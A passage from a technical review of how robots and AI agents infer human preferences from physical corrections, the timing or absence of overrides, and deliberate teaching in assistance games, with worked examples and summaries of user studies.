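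Losey and colleagues tested the remedy with a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards herself. She had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, both versions of the robot behaved identically.

### Studies with people and real arms

In the 2017 study, ten people corrected an arm as it carried a cup. It tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Each participant did every task twice with an arm that learned from pushes and twice with one that yielded and then returned to its plan. With the learning arm, people used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the movement came closer to the desired one. They also rated it higher on most scales, where 7 is the best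 score:

| Rating | Yields and returns | Learns from pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Response was unsurprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The differences in the last two rows were not significant. One participant said the learning arm seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard enough push and then do things correctly. People improved slightly on their second attempt with the yielding arm but not with the learning one, which may mean the yielding arm is easier to get used to. Losey and colleagues keep some resistance in the learning arm because a person who feels none can't easily tell what path the arm is planning or whether she needs to push again.

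The study shows that it is worthwhile for a robot to learn from pushes that people will make anyway. It doesn't show that pushes teach a robot more than demonstrations would, since the robot in the comparison condition learned nothing. The conditions also favoured learning. The researchers chose the desired movement and showed it to the participants, all of whom had technical backgrounds. The robot had only one unknown weight to learn per task, so it couldn't attribute a push to the wrong feature.

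The study of one-at-a-time learning, first published in 2018, did allow that mistake. Twelve people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high in two tasks and, in one of them, also held it at the wrong angle. When both height and angle were wrong, updating one weight at a time brought θ closer to its true value than updating both weights together. When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time robot better preserved the correct angle but learned the height less accurately.

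In both tasks, the one-at-a-time robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. But they didn't push for less time or with less force, and the arm's movements had similar regret when averaged over the two tasks. Most of the benefit was in what the robot had learned by the end, so it would help mainly in later tasks. The researchers told participants how each robot learned, and some may have adapted their pushes accordingly.

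Much more data on corrections is now available. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They used the weaker reading of a correction, that it is better than what the robot had planned, and trained a model on such comparisons. They then tested how well the model could infer the goal position in corrections it had not seen. The score measured how far the model's probabilities were from a target distribution centred on the true position, with 0 for a perfect match.

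A small neural network that compared the two paths moment by moment scored 0.07, while one that compared them only as wholes scored 0.70. Averaging over a whole path can hide the part that the person wanted to change. When Wang and Fitzgerald replaced the neural network with a weighted sum of features, the form of reward in the update rule above, the moment-by-moment score was 1.57. A weighted sum may therefore be too simple for many real corrections, although their features differed from those in the earlier arm studies.

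The best models inferred goals about as well for people outside the training data as for people in it. Wang and Fitzgerald also used the moment people stepped in as a separate source of evidence. They did not have a robot act on what the models learned, so the study doesn't show whether better inference would save people any effort.

### When the robot has no feature for what she wants

All of these methods assume that the robot's list of features includes whatever the person is trying to change. Suppose the list includes the cup's height but not its angle. A person twists the robot's wrist to stop the coffee from spilling, and the twist happens to lower the arm. The update rule can change only the weight on height, so the robot learns that she wants the cup closer to the table. When she lifts the arm back up, the robot learns the opposite, but the tilt remains uncorrected.

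Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its features explain each push before learning from it. The idea, which they first presented in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* in 2018, is that a push about a known feature should be an efficient way of changing that feature. The robot calculates the gentlest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with her actual push u. Its estimate of β is

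β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which she can push and λ is again the cost of effort. Here β measures confidence in the robot's explanation of the push, where earlier it measured how often a person makes mistakes.

Suppose the gentlest push that lowers the arm by the observed amount has a squared force of 1. If she pushed almost straight down, with a squared force of 1.2, the difference is 0.2. If she twisted the wrist with a squared force of 9, the difference is 8, and β is 40 times lower. Most of her effort in the twist had no effect that the robot can account for, so she was probably trying to change something else.

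The robot then scales down the update:

θ ← θ + α × p × [Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)]

where p is the probability that the push was about a feature it knows. At p = 1 this is the original rule. At p = 0 the robot learns nothing, so it yields to the push and goes back to its plan.

To find out how β relates to p, Bobu and colleagues had twelve people push a robot arm to change a specified feature, then ran the calculation with and without that feature on the robot's list. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the feature was on the list. Pushes meant to change a missing feature still changed the known ones appreciably, so a robot using the original rule would have drawn false conclusions from them.

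In a further study, twelve people corrected a robot arm that learned by either the original rule or the scaled one. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, regret was significantly lower under the scaled rule, and the robot's estimate of θ wandered less. When it had the feature, regret was about the same under both rules. Participants' ratings of unintended learning differed significantly between the rules, but their ratings of whether the robot did the task as they wanted did not. This is to be expected, because ignoring a push about the cup's angle keeps the robot from learning a false preference about height but leaves the cup tilted.

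Bobu and colleagues suggest that in collaborative tasks, the robot could instead respond to a low β by asking her what she meant. But the estimate of β, like Milli and colleagues' test for missing features, fails when a feature the robot knows happens to fit something she did for another reason.

Bobu and colleagues found such a case with demonstrations. They asked twelve people to guide a robot arm while keeping a cup away from their own bodies, a preference the robot had no feature to represent. Some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for, and from such a path it concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants' paths ignored the laptop, and these correctly produced low confidence. Varied demonstrations can therefore expose the mistake, but a robot that has received only one push has nothing to compare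 it with.

The opposite error occurs when the robot has the right feature but defines it differently from the person. The arm scored best on staying close to the table if it dropped to table height at once and then moved across. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural, so the robot treated their demonstrations as poor. It identified the right feature clearly only after combining all twelve demonstrations.

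### When she cannot show what she wants

A robot can also have every relevant feature and still draw the wrong conclusion if it overestimates what the person can do. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a user who steers a robot arm by joystick and wants it to carry coffee upright. Controlling all the joints is difficult, and her best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes she could have kept the cup level will infer that she wanted to spill the coffee.

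The size of the error follows from the noisily rational formula. Let the robot consider two possibilities, equally likely at first: she wants as little spilled as possible, or as much as possible. Measure the reward by the share of coffee spilled, counted as a loss in the first case and a gain in the second, and set β to 4. The same demonstration, with 75% spilled, then leads to very different conclusions:

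| Amounts the robot thinks she could have spilled | Probability that she wants the cup upright |
|---|---|
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 12% |
| 75% or 100% | 73% |
| 75% only | 50% |

In the second row, the robot infers that she chose to avoid the worst outcome available to her. In the third, it assumes she had no choice, so it learns nothing.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this pattern holds generally when the person always picks her best available option. A robot that overestimates what she can do may become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates her will, at worst, learn nothing. They therefore recommend erring towards underestimation. This makes the robot slower to learn from skilled users, because it will treat a deliberate tilt of the cup as possible clumsiness until it has more evidence.

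The robot can't wait for her to reveal her limits, because she is trying to show it good behaviour. Even if she can produce only two kinds of movement, a tilted cup and an overturned one, and β is 5, the chance that she will overturn the cup even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey instead have the robot generate alternative movements that she could probably have made. It adds small random errors to her own movements, removes some of her joystick commands, or holds the commands steadier than she did.

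They tested this with ten students who steered an arm by joystick through three tasks, each made difficult in a different way. In the coffee task, for example, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. Each person gave three to five demonstrations per task. The new method estimated θ more accurately and had lower regret than standard Bayesian IRL, which assumes that people can demonstrate anything. Participants also rated the new method significantly higher. A version that only added random errors to their movements worked less well, so the simpler alternatives mattered too.

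This evidence is about demonstrations, but corrections raise the same problem. In Jeon and colleagues' account, a person who pushes a robot arm chooses among all possible pushes, but someone who has weak hands or can reach the arm from only one side has fewer options. A weak push also changes the features less, so the update rule treats it as a mild preference even if it took all the person's strength.

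The remedy for missing features could make matters worse for her. If she can lower the arm only by pushing it at an awkward angle, her push is inefficient, and Bobu and colleagues' method would treat it as evidence that she wanted something the robot has no feature for. The robot would then learn least from the people who find pushing hardest. Their study doesn't test this, because the participants were aged 18 to 30 and came from a university campus. The robot could avoid the problem by comparing her push only with those she can make, but it would first have to learn which those are.

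## What the timing of an override, or its absence, reveals

Someone who finds it hard to push a robot arm will probably push later and less often than other people. The timing of her push is evidence about her preferences, separate from its direction. So are the periods when she leaves the machine alone, which usually make up most of the time it is working.

A person's silence is hard for a machine to interpret because it has several possible causes. She may be satisfied, she may see a fault too small to be worth correcting, she may not have noticed a fault yet, or she may be looking elsewhere. If the machine could interpret her silence correctly, it would learn something at every step without any effort from her.

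### Untouched behaviour as good enough

In *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues develop a method they first published in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). They assume that the supervisor has a range of acceptable behaviour in mind. She leaves the machine alone while it stays within that range and takes over to steer it back as soon as it leaves. So when she doesn't intervene, the machine's action was good enough, but not necessarily the best.

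The machine learns a cost for each action in each situation and always picks the action with the lowest cost. It sorts the record of each run into three groups, each with its own constraint:

- Actions well before a takeover were good enough, so their cost should be below a fixed threshold.
- Actions just before a takeover were bad, so their cost should be above the threshold.
- Her own actions during the takeover should cost less than any alternative in the same situation.

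After each run, the machine adjusts the costs to violate these constraints as little as possible across all the data so far.

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp turn under human supervision. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, because the car planned 15 steps ahead. They mainly compared the method with HG-DAgger, which learns only from what the supervisor does during takeovers.

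HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with less human control than Expert Intervention Learning, 223 steps compared with 311. But its car weaved from side to side, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for a human driver. Takeovers consist largely of swerves away from walls, so a car that learns only from them has few examples of ordinary driving. Expert Intervention Learning also learned from the periods when the supervisor didn't take over, which showed that smooth driving was acceptable.

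Spencer and colleagues also prove that, given enough rounds, a learner can get close to the best available policy for staying in the acceptable range using only when a person stops the machine and when she lets it continue. A single emergency stop reveals little about what she wants, but many of these observations together can show what she will tolerate. A learner that only copies her recoveries, however, may do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for them.

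How well the machine learns depends on how its supervisor behaves. In one simulation, a supervisor who stepped in too readily kept the car out of the varied situations it needed to learn from, while one who rarely stepped in taught it too little. In another, the supervisor was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations, and these contradictory labels made learning level off early.

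### How much a silence is worth

Expert Intervention Learning assumes a sharp boundary between what she accepts and what she corrects. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, make the decision a matter of probability instead:

P(override) = Φ((value of her option − value she expects of the machine − c) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is zero. The threshold c is how much better her option must be for her to have a 50% chance of stepping in, and it grows with the effort of doing so. A larger σ means her decisions are more erratic.

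The formula uses the value she *expects* of the machine because she usually has to decide whether to step in before she sees what it will do. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. She will probably step in, because she predicts that the robot will break the jar. If the jar were plastic, she might let the robot carry on because less is at stake, so her doing so would be weak evidence that it was moving well.

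The machine isn't given the supervisor's values or expectations, so MILE trains one neural network to represent each, fitting both to the record of when she took over and what she did. In a study with ten people supervising a robot arm, who intervened at a rate of about 30–40%, the model predicted takeovers better than both an ordinary neural network and a rule that always predicted no intervention.

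How much her silence reveals depends on c. Suppose σ is 1 and she either sees no fault, so her option is no better than the machine's, or sees a fault worth 3 points. When c is 2, she stays silent with probability Φ(2) = 0.98 if she sees no fault and Φ(−1) = 0.16 if she sees one. Silence is therefore about 6 times as likely when she sees no fault. When c is 4, the two probabilities are nearly 1 and 0.84, and the ratio falls to about 1.2.

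| Threshold c | Silence favours "no fault" by | An override favours "fault" by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 6 to 1 | 37 to 1 |
| 4 | 1.2 to 1 | 5,000 to 1 |

The last figure ignores accidental overrides, such as knocking a switch, which would lower it considerably. The harder it is to step in, the less a lack of overrides tells the designer and the more each override does. Making overrides effortless will therefore make their absence more informative, but it will also produce more overrides that mean very little.

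A machine with the wrong value of c can quickly become overconfident. Suppose it assumes that c is 2 when it is really 4, and treats each silent step as independent evidence. After three silent steps, it will put the odds of "no fault" at 233 to 1, when they should be 1.7 to 1. The people most at risk are those who find intervening hardest, because the machine will take their silence as a sign that they are content.

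One remedy is to fit the threshold to each person. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of software that carries out tasks on websites, describes each user by how often, how much and when they intervene, and whether they then return control to the agent. But a user who rarely intervenes could have a high threshold or be satisfied with the agent's work, so these counts can't determine c without an independent measure of how well the agent did.

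### People expect more of a better machine

Even one person's threshold may change with the machine she supervises. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise 64 attempts by a robot arm to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without help, a weak version of the robot would have succeeded in 25% of attempts and a strong version in 75%. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but the robot followed preset paths and everyone received the full bonus.

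The researchers expected people to trust the strong robot and therefore to miss more of its failures. The opposite happened. In the table below, the last two rows follow from the first two:

| | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Silence favours success over failure by | 9 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
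| An override favours failure over success by | 44 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

In the MILE formula's terms, people behaved as if c were lower for the strong robot. They also stepped in earlier with the strong robot, when about 15% of its path was left, compared with under 5% for the weak one. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

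These rates imply that about 26% of the weak robot's uncorrected attempts failed, and about 1% of the strong robot's. However, the paper reports 4.1% and 7.1%, and advises designers to be more wary of treating a lack of correction as approval when the robot is competent. These figures don't fit the paper's own failure and miss rates, which support being more wary when the robot is weak.

The study also varied how legible the robot's motion was. Legible motion exaggerates the movement towards a goal so that an observer can guess the goal early. It did not significantly improve people's judgement of when to step in, but the study had only ten people in each combination of conditions and could easily have missed a modest effect.

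### What the moment of stepping in adds

A larger dataset from the same task covers 120 people and 3,585 corrections. Only 876 corrections came in the first 90% of the robot's planned movement, which implies that about three-quarters came in the last 10%. People left most failing movements alone until they were nearly over, so the lack of an early correction was poor evidence that a movement would succeed.

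Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used these data to test whether the moment of stepping in helps to identify the goal a person has in mind. The method has three steps:

1. A neural network learns to predict when a person would step in if a given location were her goal. It uses seven features of the motion, such as whether the arm is heading straight for that location.
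2. For each possible location, the probability that the network gives to the actual moment of intervention becomes the evidence for that location.
3. The method combines this with a spatial estimate, based on where she grasps the robot and which way she starts to move it.

For corrections in the first 90% of the movement, an estimate that combined timing and spatial information was more accurate than one based on either alone. Including later corrections made the combined estimate less accurate than the spatial one, because people who step in late tend to grasp the robot close to the goal. Timing also added nothing once a person had finished her correction and released the robot. The benefit of using timing is therefore that the robot can start helping before she has shown it the whole movement.

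The network was also better at predicting whether people would step in than a network that used only the efficiency of the robot's path, the usual measure in noisily rational models. People appear to respond to several aspects of a robot's motion, not just to how far it is from optimal.

Wang and Fitzgerald studied the 876 corrections that came before the last tenth of the movement. They compared each corrected path with the robot's plan, and also compared moments from before the person stepped in. One version assumes that the person sees the robot's behaviour get steadily worse until she intervenes. Another assumes that she sees it improve to a peak and then get worse, and infers when the peak occurred.

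Besides goal inference, where a score of 0 is a perfect match, they tested how well the models could forecast, at each moment before a correction, how many seconds remained until it. Their tuning runs gave these averages:

| Source of the comparisons | Goal score | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| After stepping in, whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| After stepping in, moment by moment | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
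| Before stepping in, steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before stepping in, peak then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

How a person corrected the robot was the best guide to her goal, while the timing of the correction was best predicted from what led up to it. But the steady-decline model also inferred goals fairly well, even though it learned nothing from the corrected paths. A model that combined the best of each kind did well on both tasks but wasn't significantly better than the best single model on either.

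The combined model did significantly better on both tasks than a version of MILE that Wang and Fitzgerald had adapted to learn values. The original MILE learns how to act, so this comparison does not test it directly. A more general weakness of MILE is that it predicts interventions from the current situation alone. The steady-decline model's forecasts had an error of 1.18 seconds when it gave older moments full weight and 1.49 seconds when it discounted them heavily. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait for a robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking over.

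All 876 movements ended in a correction, so the forecasts cover only when a person will step in, not whether she will. They don't test what a machine should conclude when she doesn't correct an attempt.

### Late reactions

When a supervisor takes over late, the learner can wrongly treat the earlier lack of an override as approval. Suppose a car starts to drift at step 10 and its supervisor takes over at step 40. If the learner marks only the last 15 steps before the takeover as bad, it treats the drift from step 10 to step 25 as good enough.

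*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) says supervisors may step in late because they get distracted, because small errors become visible only as they add up, or because they wait to see whether the machine will recover. In the paper's model, a supervisor steps in when the errors over a recent period add up to more than her current tolerance, which rises when she is distracted or trusts the machine more.

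In this method, the person rates each takeover from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that has already happened or that they can't prevent. The rating represents their tolerance at the time. The machine then compares stretches of behaviour, and treats one that led to a takeover as worse than one that didn't only if the person was at least as tolerant during the first. If they were stricter during the first, the comparison is inconclusive, because the second stretch might have been just as bad.

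Human supervisors tested the method in three driving simulations. The table shows how often the trained car crashed or broke the rules of the road:

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| HG-DAgger (ignores silence) | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Learning with delay ratings | 34% | 24% | 40% |

On the highway, Expert Intervention Learning did worse than ignoring silence, but on the other two roads it did slightly better, so delay doesn't always make silence useless. When the researchers replaced the ratings with rough preset values, the highway failure rate of their own method rose from 34% to 58%.

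Late takeovers also make worse training examples, because they show the machine how to escape from trouble but not how to avoid it. In a simulation of a humanoid robot supervised by a computer, HG-DAgger reached an average reward of 4,165 when trained on prompt takeovers and 3,343 when trained on the same amount of data with long delays.

Some of the delay in these experiments was deliberate, because the researchers raised the target tolerance as the machine improved. But they found that human supervisors also reacted late without being asked to.

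### When nobody is watching

None of these models has a separate term for a person who isn't looking. In the earlier example with c = 2, if there is only a 50% chance that she is watching, the probability of silence is 0.99 without a fault and 0.58 with one, so the evidence for "no fault" falls from 6:1 to 1.7:1. A longer silence may not help much, because if she is either watching the whole time or not at all, with equal probability, the ratio can never exceed 2:1.

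This situation seems to be common among people who use AI agents. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) examined 255 turns in which people worked alongside an AI design agent that they could interrupt or join at any time. In 29.8% of turns they left the agent to work alone from the start, and in 14.1% they only watched. An agent that records only interventions can't distinguish these cases, even though a lack of intervention is some evidence that its work is acceptable when the person is watching and almost none when they have turned to another task.

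How often people interrupt also changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let it act without approving each step. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Experienced users may therefore interrupt more often partly because they have stopped checking actions in advance. If so, the higher rate doesn't show that they are less satisfied, and the lack of an interruption in the other 91% of turns doesn't show that they approve.

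A direct test of whether people check what they approve requires a fault that the experimenter knows about. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This decline fits the usual account of complacency, in which people check less carefully as uneventful approvals accumulate.

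By these figures, an approval was at best weak evidence that a command was safe. Even if the testers had approved every safe command, an approval would have favoured "safe" over "dangerous" by only 1.2 to 1, and by less than 1.1 to 1 late in a session. For the strong robot arm, silence favoured success by 32 to 1. The testers also had to click to approve, so doing nothing would presumably have been even weaker evidence.

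The experiment may overstate complacency. Anthropic published it in support of a feature that replaces most permission requests with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. But data from ordinary use also suggest complacency, since users approved 97% of permission requests while rejecting 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Plans may contain more to object to, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

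Designers can also use planted faults to measure how much the absence of an override reveals in a particular system. They can occasionally insert a harmless mistake and count how many the user lets through, instead of assuming a value for c. They would need to update the count regularly, since Anthropic's testers became less vigilant within a single session. Too many planted mistakes could also make people expect less of the machine, as they did of the weak robot arm.

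## Why deliberate teaching can beat being watched

The methods described so far learn as much as they can from whatever a person happens to do. When she teaches deliberately, she changes what she does to give the machine better evidence.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this situation as an assistance game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It has these parts:

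- a set S of states of the world
- a set of actions for the person, A_H, and one for the machine, A_R
- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible values of the reward parameter θ
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive
- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know
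- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

At the start, chance picks the state and θ from P₀, and only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The best pair of policies, one for each player, maximises the expected total

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, a_H, a_R; θ)]

The person's action affects this total through both its immediate reward and what the machine does after seeing it. She therefore has a reason to take an action that gives her slightly less reward now if it leads the machine to serve her enough better later to raise the total. The machine has a reason to learn θ because its own reward depends on it. These incentives exist even though the total includes no separate reward for teaching or learning.

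Watching is a special case of this game, in which the person ignores the machine and the machine's best response is to infer θ by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The players could always choose that pair of policies, so the best pair can't do worse than watching.

Finding the best pair of strategies is difficult because the players know different things. General algorithms for such cooperative problems take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game is easier, because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator chooses the machine's action and gives the person a rule, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". She follows the rule, and the coordinator learns something about θ from her action.

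This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information. Each hidden state combines a state of the world with a value of θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The machine can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its belief, meaning the probability it gives to each θ. The person needs to know the current state, the machine's belief and θ itself, but neither has to remember the rest of the history.

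### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then consider games in which the person first demonstrates while the machine learns, and then the machine acts alone. They prove that once it acts alone, the machine should act as if θ were the average of its belief. They also prove that in some of these games, when the machine assumes the person will give an expert demonstration, the person does best by giving a different kind.

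The proof is an example in which a person, and then a machine, makes paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The machine can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. It starts out treating every θ as equally likely.

An expert makes two of whichever item she values more, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If she makes two staples, a machine that expects an expert infers that θ is below 0.5. The average of that range is 0.25, so the machine makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each.

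Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly better:

| Her action | Her items are worth | The machine makes | Its items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Informative: one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.0 |

By giving up 0.02 on her own turn, she gains 4.1 on the machine's.

Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). Making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. The two totals are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, making one of each is her best action for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92. An expert would choose it only at θ = 1/2.

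The machine doesn't have to account for her teaching. When she makes one of each item, it wrongly infers that θ is exactly 0.5, but it still makes the right items. If it learned her actual rule, it would still respond to each action in the same way, so neither player would have a reason to change strategy.

The gain is small on average. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, expert demonstrations give an average total of 69, and informative ones give about 69.3. The theorem proves only that some gain exists. There was little to gain in this example, because even a machine that knew θ from the start would average only 69.28. Teaching removes about 98% of the regret left by expert demonstrations, but that regret was only 0.4% of the total.

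A person can also teach too much. To illustrate the machine's inference, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person who makes one of each whenever θ is between one third and two thirds. Her three actions are then equally likely, so the machine learns more about θ on average. But her average total would be 68.1, lower than if she hadn't taught at all. At θ = 0.35, for example, she would get 51 instead of the 59.8 she would get from making two staples.

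### Choosing an instructive demonstration

For a larger problem, nobody can list every action and work out the machine's reply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a shortcut for rewards that are a weighted sum of features. It relies on how common IRL methods work: they look for the θ under which a person would, on average, produce the feature totals that the machine observed. To teach such a machine, she works out the totals φ_θ that it would expect from someone with her preferences. She then chooses the path τ that maximises

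φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the path. The first term is the reward from the path itself. The second penalises any difference from the totals the machine expects, and η sets how much she cares about informing it.

Suppose a map has two good areas, where each step is worth 1 in area A and 0.8 in area B. A person has ten steps, and travel between the areas takes no time. An expert would spend all ten in A and earn 10. This would show the machine where the best area is but nothing about B. Suppose the machine would expect someone with her θ to spend, on average, six steps in A and four in B. If she does that, she earns 9.2, and the machine learns that both areas are good and that A is a little better. With η at 0.2, the expert path scores 10 − 0.2 × 32 = 3.6 and the instructive one scores 9.2.

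Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of a robot moving around a grid. A simulated person steered it for the first half of the time, and then it moved by itself. The reward depended on how close the robot was to each of 3 or 10 points on the map, some of them good and some bad. For each number of points, they drew 500 random reward settings and compared expert with instructive demonstrations. Lower numbers are better:

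| | Regret | Error in the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 features, expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 features, instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 features, expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 features, instructive | 4.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations cut regret by 98% with 3 features and by 73% with 10, so the gain can be much larger than in the office example. With 10 features, the machine's estimate of the reward was still poor, but most of the errors didn't affect where it should go.

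This measure of regret compares only the machine's policies and leaves out whatever the person gives up while demonstrating, so it somewhat favours teaching. The simulated person also has an advantage that real people lack, because she knows exactly which algorithm the machine uses and can calculate what it will infer.

In a further test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied β, which here is how reliably the machine expects her to choose the best path. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A machine that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what she does. If it expects perfect behaviour, she can't show it the difference between the many values of θ that share a best path. For example, it would expect a person to go straight to area A whether B was worth 0.8 or 0.1. If it expects some noise, it also expects people to spend more time in B when B is worth more, so she can show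 it B's value by how long she stays there.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports a related result about how people actually behave, rather than how the machine expects them to. When the machine had the correct model of the person, some kinds of irrational behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. For example, a short-sighted person may act differently under two rewards that would lead a rational person to act the same way.

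### A limit on teaching a literal machine

In both examples above, the machine is *literal*, meaning it assumes the person is simply doing the task. She can still teach it, but only through actions it would interpret correctly, and in some situations there are no such actions.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example in which a person and a machine build a shape from four blocks. They have already stacked two. The person places the third block and the machine places the last. The machine knows that she wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top.

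If she wants the wide shape, she must put her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either place is equally good, so a literal machine expects her to pick one at random. Let b be the probability it gave to the wide shape beforehand. When she puts her block at the side, this becomes

P(wide | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b was 0.2, the probability rises only to 0.33. The tall shape is still more likely, so the machine puts the last block on top. If she had put her own block on top, the machine would have put the last one at the side, which also completes the tall shape. She therefore can't get the wide shape from this machine whenever b is below one third. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula is already based on her never making a mistake.

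A *pedagogic* machine assumes that she is acting to inform it. If she wanted the tall shape, she would have put her block on top, since that rules out the wide one. She put it at the side, so the machine can infer that she wants the wide shape. Signaling the tall shape would have taken no extra effort, because the pair can place that shape's blocks in either order.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works whenever each goal has its own signalling actions and using them does not worsen the outcome. One round of such reasoning then gives as good a result as if the machine had known θ from the start. Their algorithm checks whether a game meets these conditions in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

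The proof assumes a person who never errs and who responds to very small differences in value. This matters because the pedagogic machine first calculates how she would teach a literal machine. When b is 0.2, a literal machine will probably build the tall shape whatever she does, so she has only a slight reason to prefer one action. By the paper's formulas, if her β is 5 and the imagined literal machine is fairly erratic, with a β of 1, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.71. If the imagined machine's β is also 5, the probability rises to only 0.26, and the pedagogic machine makes the same mistake as the literal one.

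### When both sides expect teaching

In longer tasks, each of her actions changes the machine's belief, which changes what she should do next. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solve this problem for a noisily rational person. They call the machine pragmatic, by analogy with a listener who considers why a speaker chose certain words. In this report's terms, it is a pedagogic machine.

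Let b be the machine's belief and Q(s, b, a; θ) the reward the pair can expect if she takes action a in state s. Leaving out the machine's own action, which she sees before she chooses hers, the solution has two parts:

P(a | s, b, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a | s, b, θ) × b(θ)

The first line is the noisily rational model, applied to what is good for the pair. The second is Bayes' rule, which gives the updated belief b′. The two lines depend on each other because Q includes what the machine will do later, which depends on b′, and b′ depends on how likely she was to take that action. Fisac and colleagues look for a solution that satisfies both lines, working backwards from the last step of the task. In this equilibrium, she teaches as well as she can given how the machine interprets her, and that interpretation is correct given how she teaches.

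One experiment tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a person wants either soup or salad and the machine doesn't know which. Both recipes need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. Either player can slice and chop, but only the machine can purée tomatoes for the soup or toast bread. In one example, the person wants soup, the machine initially believes she wants salad, and she does nothing on her second turn.

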